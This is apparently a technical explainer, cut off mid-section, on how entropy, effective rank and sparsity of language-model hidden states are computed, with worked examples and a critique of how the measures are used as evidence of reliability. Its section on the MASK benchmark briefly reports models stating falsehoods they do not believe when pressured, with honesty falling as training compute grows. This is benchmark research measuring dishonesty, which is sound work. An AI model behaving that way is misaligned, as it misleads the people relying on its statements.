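# Entropy, sparsity and effective rank of hidden states in fine-tuned language models, and what they show about reliability

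## Hidden states, fine-tuning and the meanings of reliability

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, each layer outputs a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Whatever the model computes about a text before it produces a word passes through these hidden states, so researchers have searched them for signs of whether a reader can depend on that word. Two common measures, entropy and effective rank, describe how evenly a set of hidden states spreads over the available directions. A third, sparsity, is the share of entries at or near zero. Researchers often compute these measures before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant, and some treat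 the results as evidence about the model's reliability.

### From a prompt to a state matrix

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are probably five here, not counting the marker that many models place at the start of a text. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, according to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025). The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of 4,096 numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's initial vector, so the vector for "France" starts out the same whatever the surrounding text.

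The layers then change it by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each position as having a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds twice. An attention block adds a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. A feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately and adds the result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer $\ell$ as

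$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

and $h_\ell$, at one position, is a hidden state. After a few layers the vector at "is" can hold information about "capital" and "France" as well. After the last layer the model rescales that vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so that they become probabilities. If " Paris" gets most of the probability, the model will usually append it, and then the whole computation runs again on the longer text.

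A single hidden state has no spread to measure, so researchers stack many of them into a state matrix. The simplest version takes one prompt at one layer and gives each token a row, which makes a matrix of 5 rows and 4,096 columns for the example. Another version gives each prompt a row. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use both in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They keep every token's state for 100 prompts per dataset, and average the token states into one vector per prompt for 1,000 prompts per dataset. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also give each prompt a row but fill it with the last token's state. The reason to prefer the last token is that attention only reaches backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching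 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. To catch wrong answers, researchers sometimes build the matrix from several sampled answers to one question, with a row for each answer.

These matrices describe different things even when they come from the same layer of the same model. Rows from one prompt show how much its tokens differ from each other, while rows from a thousand prompts show how much the prompts differ. The number of rows also limits how many directions they can spread over, so five rows can cover at most five directions.

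### What fine-tuning optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts with target responses. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of those responses, which raises the probability the model gives to each of their tokens.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and minimises

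$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference, faster than the rejected one does. Both responses can lose probability while this happens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also starts from people's comparisons of responses, but developers first use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses receive a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical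 answer is correct or a program passes its unit tests, and maximises the expected reward from that check.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of storing the update, and developers can combine it with any of the objectives above. They freeze an original weight matrix and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices have 65,536 entries in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in the original. This rank limits the change to the weights and has no fixed relation to the effective rank of the hidden states, which a LoRA update can raise or lower.

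Finished assistants have usually gone through several of these procedures. The open training recipe *Tulu 3* (2024) applies SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR, each starting from the previous stage's model. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied that recipe to OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and released the SFT and DPO checkpoints as well as the final models. A researcher who compares only the base model with the finished assistant can't tell which stage caused a difference. Zhao and colleagues chose OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B because both families offer a version with SFT alone.

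Comparisons across model sizes usually give depth as a percentage, because the same layer number can fall at different relative depths. The 7B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 have 32, 40 and 64 layers, so layer 30 is near the top of the 7B model but just below the middle of the 32B model.

### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define a system as truthful if it states only what is true, and as honest if it states only what it believes. They note that a system that has no beliefs and never states anything satisfies both definitions. They leave open how to ascribe beliefs to a model, and "what the model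 itself represents as true" is a more cautious phrase for what it believes.

A single example distinguishes most of these meanings. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure in reply to a neutral question, but writes "below 5%" in a press release that would benefit from a low number. The model is accurate on the neutral question, but its press release is neither truthful nor honest. A different model might represent the rate as 4% and give that figure every time, which makes it honest but inaccurate and untruthful. A model that replies "No comment" violates neither truthfulness nor honesty, but gets no credit for accuracy. Calibration can only be measured over many questions. If the first model gives 99% probability to each of a hundred neutral answers and 85 are right, it is fairly accurate but badly overconfident.

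The poverty figure comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which was built to separate honesty from accuracy. It contains 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that pressures the model to state a falsehood and several neutral prompts about the same fact. The benchmark treats the model's consistent answer to the neutral prompts as its belief. It scores accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing it with what the model wrote under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Belief here means a pattern of behaviour, and a language model does the scoring; it agreed with the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. Even so, the two correlations differ enough that a measure which tracks accuracy cannot simply be used to measure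 honesty.

### TruthfulQA

Many studies of hidden states take their reliability scores from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health and law, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues wanted to test for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely because the training text repeats them. They kept 437 questions after discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, and wrote another 380 without that filter.

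They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is only "I don't know", so they also rate whether answers are informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, but Ren and colleagues report that still larger models reversed this trend. A high score today may therefore depend a good deal on general capability.

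TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer, and the score is the true answers' share of the total. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and two false ones have 0.03 and 0.04, the score is 0.03 out of 0.10, or 0.3. Because the model cannot abstain, this version is closer to a test of accuracy on misconceptions than of truthfulness as Lin and colleagues define it.

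### AUROC

Studies that try to flag wrong answers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. For example, if a measure gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means the score works if its sign is reversed.

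AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves it unchanged, so AUROC does not measure calibration. It also does not account for how rare errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 20% of the right ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so more than four in five flags will be false alarms.

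### Three comparisons

Researchers who claim that an internal measure "tracks reliability" may be comparing one model's right answers with its wrong ones, different models with each other, or one model before and after fine-tuning. These three comparisons are easy to confuse because they use the same measure and sometimes the same benchmark.

Model size can confound comparisons between models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across eight models, those with lower scores on an internal entropy measure tended to be more accurate on multiple-choice TruthfulQA (rank correlation −0.80, p = 0.017). But larger models also had lower entropy, and adjusting for parameter count reduced the correlation to −0.29 (p = 0.48). With only eight models, the effect of entropy can't be distinguished from the effect of scale. Even a solid correlation would not have helped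 a user identify which answers to distrust, because a model's size is the same for all its answers.

A measure can rank models by accuracy without detecting which of a model's answers are wrong. In a made-up example, a small model has an entropy of 3 on every question and gets 50 of 100 right, while a large model has an entropy of 2 on every question and gets 80 of 100 right. The model with lower entropy is more accurate, but entropy can't separate right from wrong answers within either model, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. Pooling the 200 answers raises the AUROC to 0.66, but only because entropy identifies which model gave each answer.

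A score that separates right from wrong answers well within each of two models doesn't necessarily show which model is more reliable. Its typical level can differ between them because they differ in hidden dimension, number of layers or the way they rescale their states. Ranking the models by average score would then reflect these architectural differences.

Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version removes differences in size and, normally, architecture. But fine-tuning changes the style and length of answers as well as their correctness, and a single pair of checkpoints is one observation, however many prompts are used. If entropy drops and accuracy rises after SFT, the training may have caused both with no direct link between them. A drop in entropy also need not change how well entropy detects errors. If fine-tuning lowers the entropy of every answer by the same amount and the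 same answers stay wrong, the AUROC stays the same.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's reliability while leaving parts of its internal structure almost the same. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that nearly the same direction in hidden-state space separates true from false statements before and after fine-tuning. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models were more overconfident than their base models. A researcher who looked only at that direction would have missed the loss of calibration.

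## How entropy and effective rank are computed from a layer

To compute the matrix entropy of a layer, researchers multiply its state matrix by the matrix's transpose, find the eigenvalues of the product, divide them by their total, and compute the entropy of the resulting weights. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy. Most of the variation between papers comes from small differences in these steps, and different versions sometimes share the same name.

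### From a state matrix to its eigenvalues

Write $Z$ for a state matrix with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. A real one has thousands of columns, but four tokens with four coordinates each are enough to follow the arithmetic:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0.5&0.5\\2&-1&0.5&-0.5\\2&1&-0.5&-0.5\\2&-1&-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The Gram matrix, $K=ZZ^\top$, holds the dot product of every pair of rows:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}5.5&3&4.5&3\\3&5.5&3&4.5\\4.5&3&5.5&3\\3&4.5&3&5.5\end{pmatrix}$$

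Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a row. Since all four rows are equally long, a larger off-diagonal entry means its two rows point in more similar directions. The first token's state is closer to the third's (4.5) than to the second's or the fourth's (3).

The eigenvalues of $K$ are 16, 4, 1 and 1. They add up to 22, the total squared length of the four rows, and each eigenvalue is the part of that total along one of four perpendicular directions. In this example, the directions correspond to the four columns of $Z$, whose squared entries add up to 16, 4, 1 and 1. In a real layer, the directions are mixtures of coordinates, and finding them takes a numerical routine.

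Multiplying in the other order gives $Z^\top Z$, which has $D$ rows and $D$ columns. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer by Layer* that it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $K$, so researchers can use whichever matrix is smaller. For five tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, the Gram matrix $K$ is 5 by 5 and $Z^\top Z$ is 4,096 by 4,096. Papers often call $Z^\top Z$ the covariance matrix, although computing a true covariance matrix also involves subtracting the average row from each row of $Z$ and dividing by the number of rows. The division doesn't affect entropy or effective rank, which depend only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, but the subtraction can. Here, it would remove the eigenvalue of 16.

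A singular value decomposition of $Z$ avoids computing either product. The singular values $\sigma_i$, which are 4, 2, 1 and 1 in this example, are the square roots of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.

### Entropy and effective rank

Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives a set of weights:

$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

For the example they are 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045. Because they are non-negative and sum to one, the formula for the entropy of a probability distribution applies to them, although nothing random is going on:

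$$S_1=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i=0.23+0.31+0.14+0.14=0.82$$

The effective rank is $e^{S_1}$, or 2.28. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial for psychologists, explains such a figure as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. The four hidden states are therefore about as spread out as if they varied equally along 2.28 directions. If all four eigenvalues were equal, the entropy would be $\ln 4$, or 1.39, and the effective rank 4. If only one were above zero, the entropy would be 0 and the effective rank 1. The ordinary rank counts every non-zero eigenvalue, so it is 4 here and would still be 4 if the last three eigenvalues were a billionth of the first.

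Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, so when both are computed from the same weights, they rise and fall together and put a model's layers in the same order. A paper that reports a fall in both has therefore made only one observation. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, list dataset entropy and effective rank as separate measures, but compute both from the squared singular values of the same matrix, which has one row per prompt. If they use the ordinary Shannon entropy, either measure can be calculated from the other.

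Differences of scale can hide the relationship between entropy and effective rank. Zhao and colleagues take entropy in bits (logarithms to base 2) and divide it by $\log_2 N$, its largest possible value when there are $N$ rows and at least as many columns. Effective rank is then $N$ raised to the power of the normalised entropy. With 1,000 prompts, a rise in normalised entropy from 0.5 to 0.6 roughly doubles the effective rank, from 32 to 63.

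Averaging over prompts can also make entropy and effective rank behave slightly differently. Suppose one prompt has an effective rank of 1 and another has 9. The average effective rank is 5, but averaging the two entropies and then taking the exponential gives 3. The two averages could therefore change by different amounts, or occasionally in opposite directions, even though both measures describe the same property.

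### The order of the entropy and the participation ratio

Shannon entropy is one member of a family. Skean and colleagues define matrix entropy of order $\alpha$ as

$$S_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>0.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the expression is zero divided by zero, but its limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1 is the Shannon entropy above, which they use for most purposes. At $\alpha=2$ it becomes $-\log\sum_i p_i^2$, known as the collision entropy. The exponential of the collision entropy is the participation ratio:

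$$\text{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

In the example, the participation ratio is $22^2/(256+16+1+1)$, or 1.77. It takes little computation because it doesn't require finding the individual eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $K$, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all entries of $K$. In the example, the squared entries in each of the four rows add up to $5.5^2+3^2+4.5^2+3^2 = 68.5$, which gives the same denominator, 274.

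Raising the order $\alpha$ gives the largest weights more influence. In the example, the exponential of $S_\alpha$ is 2.91 at $\alpha=0.5$, 2.28 at 1 and 1.77 at 2. It approaches 1.375 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, where only the largest weight counts. Skean and colleagues incorrectly state in an appendix that smaller eigenvalues contribute more at larger $\alpha$.

Effective rank and participation ratio can therefore disagree. A layer with half its weight in one direction and the other half spread evenly over fifty more, 0.01 in each, has an effective rank of 14.1 but a participation ratio of only 3.9. A layer that uses five directions equally scores 5 on both, so it ranks below the first layer by effective rank but above it by participation ratio. When the two measures agree, they give slightly stronger evidence together than either does alone, because they weight the minor directions differently.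 But both are computed from the same eigenvalues, so any error in collecting the hidden states affects both.

### Squared and unsquared weights

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, introduced the term effective rank in signal processing. They wanted a version of matrix rank that varies smoothly, because ordinary rank only takes whole-number values and standard optimisation methods cannot minimise it. For any matrix with singular values $\sigma_k$, they define

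$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

without squaring. If the matrix is $Z$, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.21 and the effective rank is 3.36 instead of 2.28.

The definition is the same in both cases, and only the input matrix differs. The singular values of $Z^\top Z$ are 16, 4, 1 and 1, so its effective rank is 2.28, compared with 3.36 for $Z$. Roy and Vetterli's illustrations include a covariance matrix and a 4 by 4 matrix with a correlation parameter $\rho$. The ordinary rank of the 4 by 4 matrix stays at 4 for any correlation short of perfect, while its effective rank is 4 at $\rho=0$, 3.08 at 0.5 and 1.49 at 0.9.

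There is some reason to prefer squared weights for hidden states. Roy and Vetterli justify the phrase "effective dimension" with a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. Take $R$ independent random vectors, each with variances $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_M$ along $M$ perpendicular directions, and multiply one component from each. An exact description of all these products needs $M^R$ coefficients. As $R$ grows, a smaller number $K_R$ is enough for the relative error to approach zero, and $K_R^{1/R}$ approaches the effective rank. On average, each vector needs only that many of its $M$ directions. The effective rank in this result is computed from normalised variances. The variance of hidden states along a direction is proportional to an eigenvalue, which is a squared singular value, so the interpretation applies directly to the 2.28 and less directly to the 3.36.

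Both versions are in use, sometimes under one name. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, apply Roy and Vetterli's unsquared formula to the outputs of image models, and add a tiny constant (typically $10^{-7}$) to each weight for numerical stability. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe, but they define it with the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, so their weights are squared. They write those eigenvalues as $\sigma_i$, the usual symbol for singular values, which makes the change easy to miss. The effective rank in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* uses covariance eigenvalues too, and then divides by the number of eigenvalues so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Leaving aside whether each work subtracts the average row, these are the values they would assign to the worked example:

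| Work | Measure | Source of the weights | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roy and Vetterli | Effective rank of $Z$ | Singular values | 3.36 |
| Garrido and colleagues | RankMe | Singular values | 3.36 |
| Skean and colleagues | Matrix entropy, order 1 | Eigenvalues | 0.82 (exponential 2.28) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Effective rank | Squared singular values | 2.28 |
| Li and colleagues | RankMe | Eigenvalues | 2.28 |
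| *Latent Performance Profiling* | Effective rank, divided by 4 | Eigenvalues | 0.57 |
| *Latent Performance Profiling* | Participation ratio, divided by 4 | Eigenvalues | 0.44 |

No fixed factor converts an effective rank computed with unsquared weights into one computed with squared weights. The layer with one large direction and fifty small ones has an effective rank of 14.1 with squared weights and 44.8 without. A layer that uses 20 directions equally has an effective rank of 20 under both conventions, so it ranks above the first layer with squared weights and below it with unsquared weights. A reader therefore can't compare a RankMe value from Li and colleagues with one from Garrido and colleagues, and even which of two layers is more spread out may depend on the convention.

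This difference also causes an error in a theorem by Skean and colleagues, which states that effective rank, in Roy and Vetterli's unsquared sense, is never more than the exponential of matrix entropy. The worked example contradicts this, since its effective rank is 3.36 and the exponential of its matrix entropy is 2.28. Their proof scales both the singular values and the eigenvalues to sum to one, then treats each eigenvalue as the square of the matching singular value. All three conditions can hold only if just one singular value is non-zero. Effective rank is in fact never less than the exponential of matrix entropy. Squaring makes large values larger relative to small ones, so the squared weights are always at least as concentrated and have at most as much entropy. The two measures are equal when all the non-zero singular values are equal. The mistake affects only the stated bound, not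 the entropies that Skean and colleagues measured.

### The decay exponent α-ReQ

A further measure describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, sort the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from largest to smallest and assume that they roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_j\propto j^{-\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}}.$$

They plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position $j$ and fit a straight line. The exponent is the slope with its sign reversed, and is unrelated to the order $\alpha$ of the entropy. For eigenvalues of 16, 4, 1 and 1, the exponent is 2.16, though four points are normally too few for a reliable fit. Fitting singular values instead would halve the exponent, because each singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue and so has half its logarithm.

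If the eigenvalues follow the power law exactly, the exponent and the number of eigenvalues together determine the effective rank. With 1,000 eigenvalues, an exponent of 1 gives an effective rank of about 180 and an exponent of 2 gives about 5. With 4,000 eigenvalues and an exponent of 1, the effective rank rises to about 425. Li and colleagues note that RankMe changes with the hidden dimension while the exponent does not. They call the two "related metrics", and a lower exponent and a higher effective rank are close to being the same finding. Real spectra depart from a power law, however. Garrido and colleagues object that the assumption fails when representations collapse onto a few directions, and in their experiments RankMe was on average the better guide to choosing training settings.

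RankMe and α-ReQ were both developed to judge image models trained on unlabelled pictures, but what counts as a good value differs between them. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 models from five training methods and found that, within a method, a higher rank generally went with better classification. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and warn against using RankMe to compare different methods. Agrawal and colleagues consider exponents close to 1 best. They argue that a steep decay slows the training of a linear classifier on the representations, while a shallow one loosens the bound on the classifier's errors on new data. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques also have an exponent near 1. For language models, Skean and colleagues' conference slides recommend using the layer with the lowest entropy to get good text embeddings.

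These recommendations don't strictly conflict, because one concerns training runs, another a range of networks and layers, and the last the layers of one model. But they do mean that a fall in effective rank doesn't by itself indicate better or worse performance. Interpreting it either way requires separate evidence from the same kind of comparison.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying a matrix by a constant or rotating it leaves its effective rank unchanged. Fine-tuning could therefore double the length of every hidden state, or rotate them all in the same way, without changing any of the entropies or ranks above. The exponent α-ReQ wouldn't change either. Some other spectral scores do depend on length. For example, the log-determinant, which underlies the wrong-answer detector EigenScore, adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues without first dividing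 the eigenvalues by their total.

Rotating the hidden states does not change their effective rank, so two layers with equal effective rank may use entirely different directions. This matters when combining layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) studies hidden states for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a fast predictor propose tokens for the main model to check. The paper computes $S_1$ at every layer of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concludes that the values can help choose a single layer but do not immediately show which sets of layers work well together. It therefore adds measures that compare or combine layers.

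A large eigenvalue also doesn't mean that the model depends heavily on that direction. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from models' representations and measuring accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo 2 7B answered 97.0% of the questions correctly with nothing removed, and 96.6% without the ten directions with the largest eigenvalues. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, and keeping the top fifty gave only 30.8%. The five other models they tested showed much the same pattern. On this task, at least, the information the models needed was spread over many directions that each contribute little to effective rank. Effective rank therefore describes how variance is distributed across directions, and a model may rely on far more directions than its effective rank suggests.

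### Prompt entropy and dataset entropy

Matrix entropy is called prompt entropy or dataset entropy, depending on what the matrix rows represent. In prompt entropy, each row is a token from a single text, and researchers usually average the entropy over many texts. In dataset entropy, each row represents a whole text, normally by the average of its token states, and the result is one value for the whole collection. The last-token matrices of Li and colleagues also have one row per text, so they belong with dataset entropy.

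Neither prompt entropy nor dataset entropy determines the other, as two small examples show. Suppose there are two texts of two tokens each. If both tokens of the first text have the state $(1,0)$ and both tokens of the second have $(0,1)$, prompt entropy is 0 because the tokens within each text are identical. Dataset entropy is at its maximum, $\ln 2$, because the two texts' average states are perpendicular. If instead each text has one token at $(1,0)$ and one at $(0,1)$, prompt entropy is $\ln 2$, but dataset entropy is 0 because both texts have the same average state, $(0.5,0.5)$.

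Skean and colleagues argue that prompt entropy and dataset entropy are linked, under idealised assumptions about the model and the data. They derive that dataset entropy is larger when every prompt has maximal prompt entropy than when every prompt has minimal prompt entropy. However, their derivation omits the division by the total that their own definition includes. In each case, the text averages are vectors of equal length in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular when there are many more dimensions than texts. With the division included, dataset entropy is close to its maximum in both cases, so the difference disappears.

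A fall in prompt entropy means that the token states within a text have become more concentrated in a few directions, either because the tokens have become more alike or because a few states have become much longer than the others. When SFT produces this fall, Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the model filtering out redundant noise from pretraining. A fall in dataset entropy means that the vectors for whole texts have become more concentrated. When SFT produces this fall, they interpret it as samples moving into a tighter, task-specific arrangement. They take a lower effective rank to mean that the model encodes the task in a smaller and more efficient subspace. The measurements support the geometric part of each interpretation, but they can't distinguish the removal of noise from the loss of something useful, because the eigenvalues contain no information about what a direction represents.

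Skean and colleagues tested how prompt entropy responds to altered text in Pythia 410M, a small open model. They replaced a growing share of the tokens in Wikipedia passages. Prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers when the replacements came from the same passage, which made the text more repetitive. It rose, mostly in the first few layers, when the replacements were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Longer passages also had higher entropy before normalisation because their hidden-state matrices have more rows.

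The results for repetition fit the idea that low prompt entropy reflects redundancy. The results for random tokens fit poorly with the claim in the group's slides that high entropy means "a lot of information". Random tokens are informative in the technical sense that they are hard to compress, but they have no meaning for a reader, and a model whose hidden states spread out in response to them hasn't understood more.

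Dataset entropy depends just as much on the choice of texts. Combining two collections adds their $Z^\top Z$ matrices, and Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank of the sum is at most the sum of the separate effective ranks. Two sets of prompts with effective ranks of 10 and 15 therefore have a combined effective rank of at most 25, and well below that if they share directions. A value for mathematics problems alone is not comparable with one for a mixture of mathematics and conversation, even for the same layer of the same model.

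### Prediction entropy and attention entropy

Papers also use the word "entropy" for two quantities that don't involve a state matrix at all. Prediction entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, then

$$H_{\text{pred}}=-\sum_v P(v)\ln P(v),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For Llama 3.1's 128,256 entries the maximum is 11.8. *Latent Performance Profiling* divides by the maximum so that values lie between 0 and 1. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, which gives a prediction entropy for every layer. A plot of that quantity against depth looks just like a plot of matrix entropy, and often both have an axis that simply reads "entropy".

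Attention entropy measures how evenly an attention head spreads its weights over positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head has its own weights, which sum to one. If a head gives weight $a_{ts}$ to position $s$ when it updates position $t$, its attention entropy at $t$ is $-\sum_s a_{ts}\ln a_{ts}$. The entropy is 0 if all the weight goes to one position and $\ln t$ if the head spreads it evenly over $t$ positions.

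Prompt entropy, attention entropy and prediction entropy can differ on a single prompt. Suppose the five tokens of "The capital of France is" have states at some layer that are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The states are then as spread out as possible, and prompt entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, the maximum for five tokens. At the last position, a highly selective head in the same layer might put 96% of its weight on "France" and 1% on each of the other four tokens, which gives an attention entropy of 0.22. If the model finally gives " Paris" a probability of 97% and three alternatives 1% each, the prediction entropy is 0.17.

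Matrix entropy can also be low when prediction entropy is high. A state matrix with only one row has a matrix entropy of 0 whatever the row contains, because all of its weight lies in one direction. Yet the model may compute a nearly uniform distribution over thousands of tokens from that row. The two entropies can differ because matrix entropy depends on how a set of states line up with one another, while the alignment of a particular state with the unembedding matrix affects prediction entropy.

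Trained models also show that compact hidden states are not a reliable sign of confident predictions. Of the eight models in *Latent Performance Profiling*, Qwen-14B and Qwen-3B had both compact hidden states (a low participation ratio) and confident predictions (low prediction entropy). But Qwen-7B had the second-lowest participation ratio and a higher prediction entropy, while Mistral-7B had the second-lowest prediction entropy and only a moderate participation ratio.

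## How sparsity is measured and what it depends on

Sparsity is the share of a hidden state's coordinates that are at or near zero. Researchers can compute it from a single hidden state, whereas entropy and effective rank require a set of them. Its value depends on the choice of coordinate axes and, in the most common version, on the vector's norm.

### Threshold sparsity, the Hoyer index and the Gini index

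Threshold sparsity is the share of coordinates whose absolute value is below a cut-off $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. In the vector (0.005, 0.02, 0.5, 3), only the first coordinate is below 0.01, so the sparsity is 25%. Multiplying the vector by 0.1 gives (0.0005, 0.002, 0.05, 0.3). Two coordinates are now below 0.01, so the sparsity rises to 50%, although only the vector's scale has changed.

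The Hoyer index avoids this problem by comparing the sum of the absolute values with the vector's length. For a vector $z$ with $D$ coordinates, it is

$$\text{Hoyer}(z)=\frac{\sqrt{D}-\sum_i|z_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}}{\sqrt{D}-1}.$$

The index equals 1 if only one coordinate is non-zero, and 0 if all are equally large. In the example, the sum is 3.525 and the length is 3.041, so the index is $(2-1.159)/(2-1)$, or 0.84. Multiplying the vector by 0.1 shrinks the sum and the length by the same factor, so the index stays at 0.84.

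The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is also independent of scale. With the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest as $a_1,\dots,a_D$, it is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}\cdot\frac{D-k+\tfrac12}{D}.$$

The example scores 0.67 before and after scaling, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four coordinates.

These measures can give very different results when a hidden state contains a massive activation, a coordinate far larger than the rest. Suppose 4,095 coordinates equal 1 and one equals 1,000. Threshold sparsity is zero and the Gini index is 0.20, but the Hoyer index is 0.94. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported "sparsity" value unless the paper names the index.

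### Rotation and growth with depth

The vector (1, 0) has a threshold sparsity of 50%. Rotating it by 45 degrees to (0.707, 0.707) lowers its threshold sparsity to zero and its Hoyer index from 1 to 0. Effective rank doesn't change under rotation.

Sparsity depends on the choice of axes, and the axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. In a model like Llama, an engineer could merge the normalisation steps' per-coordinate gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, then rotate all the hidden states and adjust the matrices to compensate. The model would make the same predictions, including the same mistakes, but the sparsity of its hidden states could be very different. Massive activations show that trained models do favour some axes, so hidden-state sparsity isn't meaningless, but two models can differ in sparsity without differing in what they compute.

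Hidden-state vectors tend to get longer with depth, which is a problem for comparisons between layers. Zhao and colleagues report that the largest singular value of their state matrices rises above 500 in roughly the last fifth of the layers. Since the matrices have at most 1,000 rows, the rows in those layers must have a root-mean-square length of at least about 16.

With a fixed cut-off, this growth in vector length looks like a loss of sparsity. If coordinates follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of them are within 0.01 of zero. If every vector becomes ten times as long, the share drops to 1.6%. A plot against depth would show sparsity falling sharply, although only the scale had changed. Likewise, if fine-tuning made hidden states shorter, threshold sparsity would rise.

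### Sparsity inside the feed-forward block

Most research on sparsity in language models concerns vectors inside the feed-forward block. In nearly all recent models, the block computes

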